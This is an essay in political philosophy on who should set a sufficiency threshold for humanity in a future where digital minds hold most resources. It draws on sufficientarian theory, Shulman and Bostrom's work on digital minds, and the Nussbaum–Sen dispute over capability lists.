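# Who should decide how much is enough for humanity beside more capable AI

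## What is a sufficiency threshold, and why would humanity need one?

A sufficiency threshold is the level at which someone has enough and no longer has a special claim to more. Welfare states use such thresholds when they set a poverty line or a minimum of schooling and health care. In political philosophy, the idea is the basis of sufficientarianism, the view that justice is mainly about everyone having enough rather than the same amount.

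Some philosophers now apply the idea of a sufficiency threshold to humanity as a whole. They imagine a future in which artificial minds far more capable than humans hold most of the world's resources, and they think a surviving humanity would have a claim to enough, though not to an equal share or the largest share it could get. This view requires a threshold-setter, meaning a person, body or machine that decides how much is enough. Humans could decide through some collective procedure, or an AI system that reasons better than they do could decide. The decision could also fall to the resource holder, the party that controls the goods from which humanity's share would come.

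### Having enough

The modern debate owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer, 2021) starts from his 1987 view that people have enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than they have. Frankfurt added that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more than others.

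Later writers split this position into two claims, which Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality*, traces to the philosopher Paula Casal. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above the threshold. The negative thesis is that justice makes no further demands about who has what above it. If the threshold is 100 units of income, someone on 60 has a weighty claim to help, but a defender of the negative thesis sees no injustice between someone on 150 and someone on 150,000. An egalitarian would object to the gap itself. A prioritarian, who thinks that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would still favour the person on 150 over the richer one, but would favour the person on 60 more strongly.

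The negative thesis has attracted most of the criticism. The political philosopher Liam Shields objects, in Vandamme's summary, that its defenders cannot condemn huge inequalities among people above the line, or policies that take more from the worse off than from the better off when both have enough. Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, therefore keeps the positive thesis and adds a "shift thesis". He holds that once people have enough, there is "a discontinuity in the rate of change of the marginal weight" of the reasons to benefit them further. The negative thesis then becomes a special case, in which the shift is from some distributive reasons to none.

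Shields describes two ways in which a shift can come about. The first involves satiable reasons, which lose their force once a person has what they call for. He argues that there is such a reason to secure the social conditions of freedom, under which people can hold their beliefs freely. Someone who has those conditions has no further claim on that ground, though other grounds may remain. A shift can also occur where two insatiable reasons cross. Suppose that one reason gives a weight of 10 to the first unit of some good, 9 to the next, 8 to the one after, and so on, while another gives a weight of 5 to every unit. (The steady 5 is Shields's figure; the falling numbers are only an illustration.) The falling reason is heavier for the first five units, the two tie at the sixth, and the steady reason is heavier after that. At the crossing the weight stops falling but does not jump, and this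 change of slope is the discontinuity in his definition. For prioritarians, by contrast, the weight usually falls at a continuous rate.

Shields leaves open which principle should apply above the threshold. Vandamme calls this agnosticism about the remaining inequalities, and contrasts it with Frankfurt's indifference to them. On the negative thesis, a human population that had reached its threshold would have no claim of justice to anything more. On the shift thesis, it might have such a claim, depending on the further principle. An egalitarian would still care about the gap between humans and the other minds, whereas a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would give any further resources to whoever would gain most from them.

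A sufficiency view must also specify how strongly to prioritise benefits below the threshold. Timmer distinguishes absolute priority, under which no benefit above the threshold can outweigh a benefit below it, from weighted priority, under which a large enough benefit above the threshold can. Shields rejects absolute priority because it always favours tiny gains for the badly off over huge gains for the well off. The choice has large consequences when the beings above the threshold are numerous and gain a great deal from each unit of resources. For example, absolute priority would favour a tiny benefit to one human just below the threshold over any benefit to a trillion flourishing digital minds.

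### Minds with stronger claims

The argument that humanity might need such protection comes largely from Shulman and Bostrom (2020), two researchers then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* begins with Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment of the "utility monster", a being that gains so much more from every sacrifice than others lose that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think that conscious machines could make it real, and they prefer the term super-beneficiary, "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They distinguish this from the more controversial idea of a being with a higher moral status than humans. Most of their argument requires only that a digital mind could matter as much as a human does.

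They list nine routes to super-beneficiary status:

- **Reproduction.** Software copies itself quickly and cheaply, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans.
- **Cost of living.** If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same budget would buy 120 times as many months of life.
- **Speed.** Fast hardware could pack thousands of subjective years into one calendar year.
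- **Balance of pleasure and pain.** Designers could leave out much of the suffering and boredom that evolution built into humans.
- **Range of pleasure.** They might also make possible states of bliss that no human brain can reach.
- **Cheap preferences.** A mind could want something trivially easy to provide, such as that someone press a particular red button at least once.
- **Strong preferences.** A mind could want things with superhuman intensity, though Shulman and Bostrom find this harder to make sense of, since there is no agreed scale for comparing the strength of desires between minds.
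- **Objective goods.** Some philosophers count knowledge, friendship and achievement as good in themselves, and digital minds could have far more of each.
- **Size.** The most efficient mind for producing well-being may be much smaller or much larger than a human one.

Several of these routes depend on a particular theory of well-being. Intense pleasure matters most if well-being consists in pleasure, and easily satisfied wishes matter only if it consists in getting what one wants. Shulman and Bostrom are confident because at least one route seems open on most popular theories. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, objects to the argument from reproduction. A huge digital population would be evidence that digital minds will produce most future well-being, but it would not show that they produce more well-being than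 humans from the same resources, either individually or as a group. The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the arguments from cost of living and speed, which concern efficiency directly.

If super-beneficiaries already existed, Shulman and Bostrom write, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. Few people are simple utilitarians, but familiar egalitarian practices could also leave humans without enough to live on. Suppose a government pays a tax-funded universal basic income to people whom AI has put out of work. If rapidly multiplying digital minds have an equal right to it, an equal stipend must fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is less than a human needs. A stipend that aimed at equal benefits would go mostly to digital minds, because the money that buys a human one more day might buy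 a digital mind a year. Equal votes would not protect humans either, since a digital supermajority would control both the transfers and the property system.

Humans could answer that they are entitled to favour their own kind, as states favour their citizens over needier foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom do not rule this out, but they point out that people have used similar arguments to defend racial oppression and the abuse of animals. An appeal to shared community would not clearly exclude digital minds, because some of them might work as people's administrators, advisers and assistants.

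A claim to enough has an advantage over these defences because humans can make it without being efficient users of resources or superior to anyone, and because it is limited, which leaves the rest for others. However, digital minds could make the same claim. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour large numbers of short-lived minds, which their owners would delete and replace as newer editions came out. Many of these minds might fall below any plausible threshold of their own. Guaranteeing everyone enough would then exhaust the budget much as the basic income does, unless something limited the number of claimants. Shulman and Bostrom consider such limits, including quotas on reproduction or a bond from anyone who creates a new mind, and argue that societies would accept similar rules for humans who could copy themselves at will.

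### A compromise and three minimal levels

Shulman and Bostrom's solution relies on the size of the future economy. They compare three policies. Policy A gives humans everything, policy B gives the super-beneficiaries everything, and policy C gives the super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

A total utilitarian would rate C about 99.99% as good as B. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, C may be more than 90% as desirable as A, given the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible. They therefore favour making C more likely and both A and B less likely, to hedge against moral error, to respect the variety of moral views, and for reasons of strategy or realpolitik.

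C is a compromise, and the argument for it does not establish that 0.01% is enough for humanity. A share of 0.1% would still give the total utilitarian 99.9% of the best outcome, and a share of 0.001% might still leave humans immensely rich. The argument supports the existence of a good bargain, but many other shares would support it equally well. The 90% estimate comes close to a judgement about how much is enough, because it makes sense only if a tiny part of a vast fortune brings most of what people want from wealth. Shulman and Bostrom give no calculation for that estimate.

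The same two authors later came nearer to naming levels. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that all of humanity should have a significant slice of the gains in a good outcome. They add that one could make "plausible but decreasingly strong" cases for three minimal levels:

- A fantastically good life, at the least, should be open to everybody, and people should also be free to develop in "posthuman" directions.
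- Each person's share should be no smaller than a quadrillionth of all the resources within reach in the universe, on the assumption that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them.
- Incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible natural resources and wealth, for example 10%, with a broad distribution.

Bostrom and Shulman put these levels forward "very tentatively", like everything else in the paper. They say they want to invite discussion and are not ready to endorse the propositions confidently or "officially". The three levels measure different things. The promise of a fantastically good life concerns how people fare, however many resources that takes. The quadrillionth is a quantity of resources for each person, and the 10% concerns what humanity controls, which is a matter of power as well as comfort. All three are minimums. Saying that people should have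 at least this much does not imply that their special claim ends there, as setting a sufficiency threshold would.

The numbers are very far apart. If each of eight billion people had one quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of the total, their shares would add up to 8 × 10⁻⁶ of it, or 0.0008%.

| Level | Share of all accessible resources, for eight billion people | Compared with a quadrillionth each |
|---|---|---|
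| One quadrillionth for each person | 0.0008% | 1 |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 12.5 times |
| 10% for incumbent humanity | 10% | 12,500 times |

The table has no row for the fantastically good life because Bostrom and Shulman give no figure for it. The bottom figure also depends on who counts as a claimant. Bostrom and Shulman think past generations should perhaps be equal beneficiaries, because the living can still benefit the dead, for instance by carrying out their wishes. With a hundred billion claimants instead of eight billion, a quadrillionth each would come to 0.01%, the same share as policy C.

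Who sets the threshold could therefore matter a great deal. Two setters could both start from Bostrom and Shulman's list and choose shares that differ by a factor of 12,500. Human lives might differ by much less than that, if the smallest share already provided everything a person could use. But whoever held the rest of the resources would lose nearly in proportion to the human share, since a total utilitarian would count a 10% share for humans as roughly a tenth of all possible value lost. So humans would have an interest in a larger share than the resource holder would.

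Three questions about a sufficiency threshold are easy to confuse: what the right level is, who can best judge it, and who has the right to set it. The first may or may not have an answer that is independent of what anyone decides. The second is about competence, and the third is about what political philosophers call legitimacy. A nutritionist may know better than any parliament how much food a child needs, but parliament has the right to set the level of child benefit, even if it sets the wrong one. Similarly, an AI judge might estimate humanity's threshold more accurately than any human assembly, but someone would still have to show why humans must accept its ruling.

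## Is "enough" something to be discovered or something to be decided?

An AI judge can estimate humanity's threshold accurately only if that threshold already exists. The lethal dose of a drug is a fact, so the best pharmacologist available is the right person to ask about it. A speed limit, by contrast, has to be chosen. Engineers can work out how many more people will die if a town raises its limit from 30 to 40 miles an hour, but they cannot calculate how much saved travel time would justify those deaths. The town council has to decide that, however good its engineers are.

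Humans have a strong reason to consult whoever judges best if the sufficiency threshold is something to discover, like a lethal dose. But if it has to be decided, like a speed limit, better judgement settles less of the question and who decides matters more.

### Why here and not slightly higher?

A common objection to sufficientarianism is that well-being and resources vary smoothly, and critics doubt that anyone could show that "enough" begins at one particular level. Hiebert (2015), in *Is Sufficientarianism Sufficient?*, quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson asking, "Why here and not higher or lower?" Paula Casal likewise asks for a principled line that gives "determinate and plausible guidance" to the people who distribute goods.

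Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, explains why an arbitrary threshold would be a serious fault. Crossing the threshold changes what a person can claim, so two people whose lives differ only slightly may receive very different treatment. If the threshold is set arbitrarily, that difference in treatment is arbitrary too.

Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, gives several replies. Sometimes the right level is clear. If all that matters is that people are well nourished, the threshold is the point at which they have enough food for that, and extra food adds nothing to their claim. In other cases the verdict is clear even though the exact level is disputed. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, nobody needed a precise definition of basic needs to see that many survivors lacked food, housing and health care. Timmer also points out that anyone who divides a scale into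 ranges has accepted a threshold between them. People who see good reason to separate deprivation from adequacy therefore have good reason to believe in a threshold.

That last argument supports the existence of a threshold but doesn't show where it is. The same is true of an example in Roger Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003). Crisp imagines a choice between giving fine wine to ten rich people and giving it to ten thousand even richer ones, and he sees no reason to favour the ten because they are worse off. Most people would favour the worse off if they were in severe pain, so the special claim of the worse off seems to end somewhere between severe pain and wealth. Aid workers can often manage without knowing exactly where, because they only have to see who needs help now, but a resource holder about to hand over a fixed share would need a figure.

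Some sufficientarians respond by making the threshold vague. Timmer allows for a band of levels that are neither clearly above nor clearly below it. Decision-makers could treat everyone in the band as below the threshold, or put the burden of proof on those who say that these people already have enough. Both rules favour the people in the band. Timmer's third suggestion is to let decision-makers use their discretion, which leaves the question to whoever holds that power.

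Others use several thresholds. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, describes the basic idea of sufficiency as "a privileged level of well-being", but his own theory has three. Below the personhood threshold, people cannot fulfil the complex desires that make a life fully human. The pain threshold is higher, and the luxury threshold is higher still. The more thresholds someone is below, the more it matters to benefit them. Misplacing one threshold matters less on this theory, because no single threshold marks the whole difference between a strong claim and none. Hiebert replies that if one privileged level is hard to defend, three will be harder.

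Davies sets two thresholds. People who find their lives intolerable have an especially urgent claim, and people who are content have a weaker one. He argues that neither threshold is arbitrary, because a small change in circumstances can make a barely bearable life unbearable, which is a large moral difference. This argument works well for one person, whose own reaction marks the threshold, but less well for a whole species, because people become content at very different levels.

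Davies himself gives a reason why a single human standard may not work for everyone. Everyone needs oxygen and food, but bare survival is far too low a standard. Higher standards usually include the ability to plan one's own life, yet some people with severe cognitive disabilities can live well without it. Any single figure for humanity would therefore reflect a view about whose idea of enough should count.

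Hiebert concludes that sufficientarians have no principled threshold to offer, but that policymakers should keep using thresholds because they give clear guidance and measurable targets. In *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, Hickey (2023) similarly thinks there can be good reasons to adopt upper limits on wealth that are "legally or politically defensible, even if in some sense metaphysically arbitrary". People who defend a threshold in this way concede that it is partly a decision, and they should explain who may make it.

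### The judge in each account

Harry Frankfurt's test for having enough is contentment. Content people may know that they would enjoy having more, but they have no active interest in getting it. On this account the threshold is a fact about a person's own attitudes, which that person usually knows best. However, Frankfurt also counts people who *could reasonably* be content, and someone else may have to judge what is reasonable. The philosopher Robert Huseby adds that people must be content for good reason and not, for example, because someone has manipulated them. That condition also calls for an outside assessor.

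Crisp's judge is an impartial spectator, who imagines the position of everyone affected and feels more concern for people the worse off they are. The threshold is the welfare level at which this compassion stops. No such spectator exists, and in a reply to the philosopher Larry Temkin, Crisp (2003) describes it as a heuristic whose compassion "tracks" just claims. The real judge is therefore whoever can best work out what the spectator would feel, and an AI system without human prejudices might seem well qualified. It would also have to be impartial between species. In one of Crisp's cases, a thousand humans in considerable pain have a welfare level of 6 and a contented dog has a level of 3. If the threshold is 5, better biscuits for the dog take priority over pain relief for the humans, and Crisp is prepared to take that result seriously. Humans living beside much happier minds might be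 in the dog's position.

Martha Nussbaum sets the threshold at a life worthy of human dignity. She herself drew up a list of central capabilities, the things that people must be able to do and be. Each country then fixes the required level of each capability through its constitution, legislature and courts. The economist Amartya Sen disputes that a philosopher should draw up the list.

On Liam Shields's view, the judge of what is enough is whoever can identify the point at which the reasons for benefiting someone change. If the change comes from one reason starting to outweigh another, anyone who knew the reasons' weights could calculate the point, but assigning the weights takes moral judgement. Timmer argues that a single reason can also produce a shift. Someone who cares only about equal opportunity may first want everyone to have enough to pursue opportunities at all, then want rough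 equality among those who do. So the judge must also know which kind of change to look for.

### A floor, a region and a point

These accounts are compatible with a mixed view, in which facts determine the minimum people need to survive. Above that minimum, values rule out shares that are plainly too small for a decent future and shares so large that humanity's special claim to more has plainly ended. Several of the remaining shares are equally defensible, so someone has to choose one.

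Sunlight gives a simple example. Suppose that a resource holder plans to surround the Sun with solar collectors and asks how much light to leave for humanity. It could begin with the light that Earth receives now. Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun, with a radius *d* equal to the distance from the Sun to Earth, about 149.6 million kilometres. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, which has an area of 4π*d*². Earth, whose radius *R* is about 6,371 kilometres, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². The Sun shines almost equally in all directions, so Earth's share of its output is the ratio of the two areas:

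π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Sun gives off roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Humanity uses around 2 × 10¹³ watts in total, nearly nine thousand times less.

Scientists can estimate how much sunlight the biosphere needs to survive, and it is close to the present amount. If the Sun dimmed by a little under 2%, the planet would cool by about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm it. A much deeper cut would destroy most of the ecosystems that people depend on, although some microbes deep underground would be largely unaffected. Even this minimum therefore rests on one value judgement, that the living world worth keeping is something like the present one. Few humans would dispute that, and the rest can be settled by measurement.

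Science is much less helpful above the floor. If human energy use grew by 2% a year, in about 460 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. Physicists can calculate that, but they cannot say whether "enough" includes such growth, or settlement beyond Earth, which would need light that now misses the planet. Bostrom and Shulman's first minimal level also includes the option to become something other than human. The resources needed for that are even harder to estimate, because they would depend on what people chose to become, and that choice has no obvious upper limit.

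The proposed shares are far larger than the floor. Applied to the Sun's output alone, Bostrom and Shulman's quadrillionth per person would give eight billion people together about 17,600 times the light that Earth intercepts. Their 10% would come to about 220 million times the light that Earth intercepts.

Shared values could rule out many amounts as too little or too much. Most people would probably think humanity had too little if it could survive on Earth but never build or explore anything further. Most would also think that eight billion people could have enough with less than nine-tenths of the Sun's light. But it's hard to see what would make 10,000 times the sunlight Earth now receives the correct amount and 11,000 times the wrong one.

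Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, explains how a decision can settle a question that reasoning leaves open. He imagines a neighbourhood with no custom about noisy parties. Noise is clearly permissible at 8 p.m. and clearly impermissible at 3 a.m., but there is no exact moment at which it becomes wrong, and a party that is noisy until 11.30 p.m. may be neither clearly permissible nor clearly impermissible. The residents' association then agrees unanimously that parties may be noisy until midnight and no later. This makes the 11.30 party permissible, because the neighbours have given up any claim to quiet before midnight, and it commits them all to ending the noise by then.

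The same two powers, to waive a claim and to take on an obligation, could fix a point in the region for humanity. Humans could settle for a low point by waiving any claim to more, and the resource holder could settle on a high one by binding itself to provide that much. Neither can exercise the other's power, so the resource holder cannot make a small share sufficient by waiving humanity's claims. Nor could an AI judge, unless humans had authorised it to act for them.

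The limits of Dougherty's mechanism matter more for humanity than for a street. His residents all agree, but some humans would object to almost any settlement, and people not yet born cannot waive anything. Agreements also create obligations only if the parties enter them voluntarily and understand the terms. Both conditions would be in doubt if one side held nearly everything and understood far more than the other.

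According to Dougherty, people who face an arbitrary moral choice would rather toss a coin than let somebody pick because everyone can see that the coin is unbiased, while doubts remain about a person's motives, especially when that person's own interests are at stake. The same doubts would arise if either the resource holder or humans picked a point within the region, since both have interests at stake. A superior judge could show that a proposed share would not sustain the future that people wanted from it, but it would have no better reason than anyone else to pick 10,000 over 11,000.

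### If there is a correct point after all

Moral realists hold that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or decides. Many of them could still accept the mixed view, because a truth can be imprecise. It is a fact that some men are bald, yet no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. The realists who challenge the mixed view believe there is a precise answer even within the region, so that 10,000 might be right and 11,000 wrong.

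In another paper, Dougherty describes an outlook of this kind, in which the ethical world is "perfectly chiseled" even though we cannot know where its lines fall. It belongs to a wider theory of vagueness, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defended in a 1994 book. On that theory, when a boundary seems indeterminate, we are just ignorant of where it lies, so there is a last second at which the party is permissible, but the neighbours cannot tell which one it is.

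If this realist is right, anyone who picks a point from the region is guessing and will probably be wrong. Better judgement would then be more valuable, because a judge who could detect finer moral differences might narrow the region, although someone would have to establish that AI judges were more accurate. The direction of the error would also matter, since too low a share would deprive humans of something owed to them, while too high a share would take resources from others when humans already had enough. Timmer's rule of treating doubtful levels as below the threshold would make the first error less likely and the second more likely.

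Even if the realist is right that there is a correct amount, someone still has to decide how much to allocate. A resource holder that has to allocate sunlight this century cannot act on a truth that nobody can find. Waivers and promises also change what is owed, whether or not a correct share exists. Suppose the correct share is 10,000 times Earth's present light. If humans freely settled for 9,000 times, they would give up their claim to the rest, and if the resource holder promised 11,000 times, it would owe that much. A realist who accepts that promises bind and that people can waive what others owe them should accept both results.

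The realist's objection is stronger against someone who imposes a figure without agreement. On the mixed view, the procedure might be unfair, but any figure within the region would be acceptable. On the realist's view, the figure could also be mistaken.

The two sides would also find it hard to tell which was right. Dougherty observes that people often cannot say whether a moral question has no determinate answer or merely a difficult one, because the border between the two is itself vague. An AI judge might announce that the region was far narrower than humans had supposed. It might have discovered this, or it might have given its own weight to growth, settlement and the freedom to change. Humans could use instruments to check its figures for sunlight, but not to find out which of these it had done.

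## Should philosophers or the public set the level?

Human experts who name a threshold may put their own values in place of other people's, as an AI judge might. The most developed dispute about whether experts should name one is between Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. Both work within the capability approach, which Sen introduced in 1979. A capability is a real opportunity to be or do something of value, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates the idea with a bicycle, which gives most people a means of transport but gives none to a person without legs, even one who finds it delightful.

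Nussbaum and Sen agree that neither possessions nor satisfaction shows how well off a person is, but they disagree about who should choose the capabilities that a just society must secure.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum holds that a fully just society must guarantee every citizen ten central capabilities, each up to a threshold. They are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

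Crocker (2008), in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, reconstructs Nussbaum's argument. Every person is an end, not a tool for others, and has a dignity that rests on the ability to shape a life in cooperation with other people. A life worthy of that dignity requires certain opportunities, which Nussbaum's list names. She wants philosophers to draw up the list because everyday ideas are often muddled, and because tradition, self-deception and adjustment to grim conditions distort what people want. She also fears that majorities will override the rights of minorities, so she wants constitutions to protect every item. In her view, a government may not make up for too little of one capability with more of another, for instance by taking away the right to vote and providing better hospitals.

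In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, Nussbaum (2015) argues that each country should set most of the levels for itself, partly in light of its history. Her main example is Indian schooling. In 2010 India made compulsory education an enforceable constitutional right, although many schools were in terrible condition. Some states, particularly Kerala and Tamil Nadu, had already come close to enrolling every child in elementary school, so the new level was high but known to be achievable. From 2001 the Supreme Court had also ordered schools to serve a midday meal, with calorie and protein guidelines that change with medical knowledge and with what is feasible. The legislature, judges and nutritionists each helped set the threshold.

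Free speech is an exception, because here Nussbaum proposes the level as well as the item on the list. She used to think that Germany's history justified its ban on anti-Semitic publications, but that the same ban would be wrong in the United States. She changed her mind after campaigns in India against books about Hinduism showed her that people could abuse exceptions based on history to suppress unwelcome opinions. She now defends a high and nearly uniform level of freedom of speech, religion and association in every country, and adds that anyone is free to argue the other side.

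Nussbaum also claims to be open to correction. Crocker reports that discussions with Indian women's groups led her to put more weight on bodily integrity, property rights, employment and freedom from humiliation. She recommends the list to elected parliaments and says that her theory would be "a prescription for tyranny if it bypassed the nation". Crocker asks what follows if citizens reject the list. Nussbaum has been willing to consider economic pressure on governments that commit egregious violations of human dignity, so she does not always rely on recommendation alone.

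Her view of foreign aid comes closest to humanity's position beside a resource holder. She argues that richer nations have a moral duty to help poorer ones reach their thresholds, but must not bypass the recipients' own democratic choices. The recipients set the level and somebody else pays part of the cost. In India, the level stayed realistic because other states had shown what was achievable. But a resource holder that controlled most of the Sun's output could provide almost any level that humans named, so requiring the level to be high but possible would hardly limit humans' claim, and some other reason would be needed to limit it.

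### Sen's objection to a final list

Sen does not object to lists as such. He accepts the United Nations' Human Development Index, which compares countries by purchasing power, length of life and education. But he rejects, in a phrase that Crocker quotes, "a grand mausoleum to one fixed and final list of capabilities".

One reason is that the right items and weights depend on the purpose. An index for comparing poor countries can be short, while a town deciding what to do for disabled residents needs far more detail. Sen also thinks that societies learn, so a list that nobody could change would rule out progress in moral understanding. His deepest objection is that a theorist who fixes the list takes over work that belongs to public reasoning. He and the economist Jean Drèze argue that even "needs", which people often treat as fixed, can change when citizens exchange information and hear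 one another's views. Discussion therefore helps to form opinions about the threshold as well as collect them.

Some conflicts between values also seem to call for a public choice. *Reasoning about Development* (Wells, 2013) gives Sen's example of life expectancy. Women tend to live several years longer than men, mainly for biological reasons. If justice required only an equal capability to live a long life, doctors should favour men. Most people would find that unfair, but a list of capabilities that includes long life doesn't determine how to weigh it against fairness in medical care.

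Sen doesn't expect the public to agree on everything. Suppose that four groups of citizens value a unit of literacy at *r* units of health, where *r* is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5. A life with one unit of literacy and two of health is worth *r* + 2, and a life with two of literacy and one of health is worth 2*r* + 1. The first is worth 1 − *r* more, so all four groups prefer it despite their different weights. If the second life has five units of literacy instead of two, the difference becomes 1 − 4*r*. The groups at 1/2 and 1/3 now prefer the more literate life, the group at 1/5 prefers the healthier one, and the group at 1/4 is indifferent.

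This method can rank many lives, but it does not set the threshold for having enough. Two groups could agree that one life is better than another and still disagree about whether both are above the threshold. Citizens would need another procedure to set it, and Wells notes that critics have found Sen's account of that procedure unclear. Sen accepts that democratic decisions can be bad.

### Positions in between

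Crocker, a specialist in the ethics of development, sides mostly with Sen but wants to supply the procedure that Sen's account lacks. He accepts that humans have dignity but doubts that the idea supports any particular item on Nussbaum's list. He finds it hard to see how the dignity of someone with advanced dementia depends on being able to play or to control her surroundings. On his deliberative view, citizens should exchange reasons, adopt their own constitution and remain free to revise it. They can use a philosopher's list as a menu. He still wants constitutional protection for the most basic capabilities, because he doesn't trust a bare majority with them either. Where a country can't afford all ten capabilities at once, Nussbaum regards the choice as tragic, whereas Crocker would let a democratic body decide which to secure first.

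In *The Capability Approach and Deliberative Democracy* (2008), Crocker includes the decision procedure among the things a group may choose, so the group could vote or defer to an authority or an expert. He quotes Sen's example of a diner who might ask a friend who knows the restaurant to order for her, or might insist on speaking for herself even though the friend would express her views better. On this account, a public could ask an AI judge to set its threshold without giving up its claim to decide, as long as it had chosen to ask and could change its mind.

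Crocker's example of the Huaorani, a small people in the Ecuadorian Amazon, shows why outsiders may misjudge what is enough for others. Oil companies, settlers and conservation projects were transforming the region. In the village of Quehueire Ono, the Huaorani combined their traditional life with modern tools they had come to depend on, and literacy was among the tools they valued most. An outsider who wanted to secure enough for them might have tried only to preserve their traditional life.

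Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, defends the philosophical side. He separates epistemological objections, about whether a philosopher can know enough to write a list, from political ones, about whether she may decide for others. In his view, Sen's supporters wrongly assume that a philosopher who writes a list bypasses democracy. She can offer it as one citizen among many and leave the decision to the vote, which Claassen argues respects democracy more than the rival position does. He adds that philosophers who connect their lists to public debates and other evidence may, ironically, attract more political criticism for doing so, perhaps because a list presented as reflecting public opinion can look like a substitute for asking the public. An AI judge that had studied millions of people's opinions would be especially open to that complaint.

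Morten Byskov, another philosopher, thinks we don't have to choose between the two camps. In *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* (2017), he argues that Claassen's side overestimates the need for theory, while Sen's supporters could learn from the problems that philosophers raise. He wants philosophy to strengthen democratic selection instead of competing with it.

The economist and philosopher Ingrid Robeyns takes a different approach and proposes rules for anyone who selects capabilities. In a 2003 article on gender inequality she gives five criteria:

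- The selector should state the list explicitly, and discuss and defend it.
- She should explain and justify the method that produced it.
- The level of detail should suit the purpose and the audience.
- If the list is for practical use, she should draw up an ideal version before a second one that allows for limits such as missing data or money.
- The list should leave out nothing important and include nothing that reduces to another item.

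These criteria do not settle who should have the final word, but they make a selector's choices easier to challenge. The separate ideal version matters most when somebody powerful supplies the resources. If an AI judge published it alongside the feasible threshold, humans could see how far the resource holder's budget had lowered the threshold and ask for reasons, which they could not do from the feasible threshold alone.

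### People who ask for too little

Sen and Crocker rely on people to say what they need. Nussbaum's strongest argument against leaving everything to the public is that people in poor circumstances can come to want less, which is known as having adaptive preferences.

What people want depends partly on what they expect to get. Someone who has been poor or mistreated for years may stop wanting a better life, or stop thinking that she has a right to one. If many voters have adapted in this way, they may vote for a threshold below what justice requires, and the people who most need its protection will lose most. Nussbaum concludes that a just society needs a standard that does not depend on people's present wishes.

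Nussbaum's cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000) come from India. Vasanti, from Gujarat, stayed for years with a husband who drank, gambled and beat her. She found the abuse painful but seems to have thought that women had to put up with such things, and only later came to see it as a violation of her rights. Jayamma worked for decades at a brick kiln in Kerala, where women carried the bricks for less pay than the men and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They showed no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it.

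Sen accepts the facts behind this argument, and he had earlier used similar cases to criticize utilitarians for measuring well-being by satisfaction. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who are objectively very ill may sincerely say that their health is fine. But Sen concludes only that satisfaction is a bad measure. It doesn't follow that a philosopher should choose a better one on people's behalf.

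His supporters can reply that public discussion often corrects the problem. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their view once they had information and the company of other women in their position. This is a reason to distrust quick polls and to want more public reasoning. Observers can also misread silence. Jayamma may have known that her pay was unfair but seen no point in complaining. If so, she still wanted fair pay, and a safe way to say so might have been enough.

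Nussbaum also applies the argument unevenly. Wells quotes her rule that a habituated preference against any item on the list will not count in social choice, while an equally habituated preference for the item will. Both preferences come from habit, so only the list determines which one counts. Anyone who says that a wish has shrunk must already have some idea of how large it should have been. Adaptive preferences therefore give us a reason to doubt some votes, but they cannot show that Nussbaum's list is the right replacement. She has to defend the list by appealing to dignity, a step Crocker finds weak.

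I think the argument is more worrying for humanity as a whole than for a single village. A villager without clean water can learn that people elsewhere have it, but nobody has ever lived in a society with thousands of times the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. Today's voters might accept a comfortable version of present life because they could not picture anything more. An expert could help by describing the alternatives, and she would not have to choose for them, which could be paternalistic.

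Habit can also make people want more. Humans are used to being the most powerful species on Earth, and some might regard a less prominent position as too little. Nussbaum's rule would not filter out that wish, because it could pass for a preference for control over one's environment, which is on her list. The adaptation she describes can happen without anyone causing it, and her argument does not cover a powerful party that reshapes people's wants on purpose.

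### Enough to take part

The other main argument accuses the democratic position of circularity. It runs as follows:

1. A threshold is legitimate only if the people concerned choose it through a fair public procedure.
2. A procedure is not fair if some of them are too hungry, frightened or uneducated to take part effectively.
3. Everyone must therefore have enough to take part before a fair vote can begin.
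4. This minimum is itself a threshold, so somebody has to fix it before the vote.
5. If the public fixes it by a vote, that vote needs a fair procedure too, and so on without end. If a theorist fixes it, at least one threshold is legitimate without a public choice.

Crocker's own theory, as Wells explains, requires all adult citizens to pass a threshold of sufficiency in political liberty, economic functioning and the rule of law, along with rough equality and fair procedures for deliberation. Claassen objects that a democrat who says this is doing what he criticises philosophers for doing, because he has replaced a theory of justice with a theory of democracy that contains its own list of requirements.

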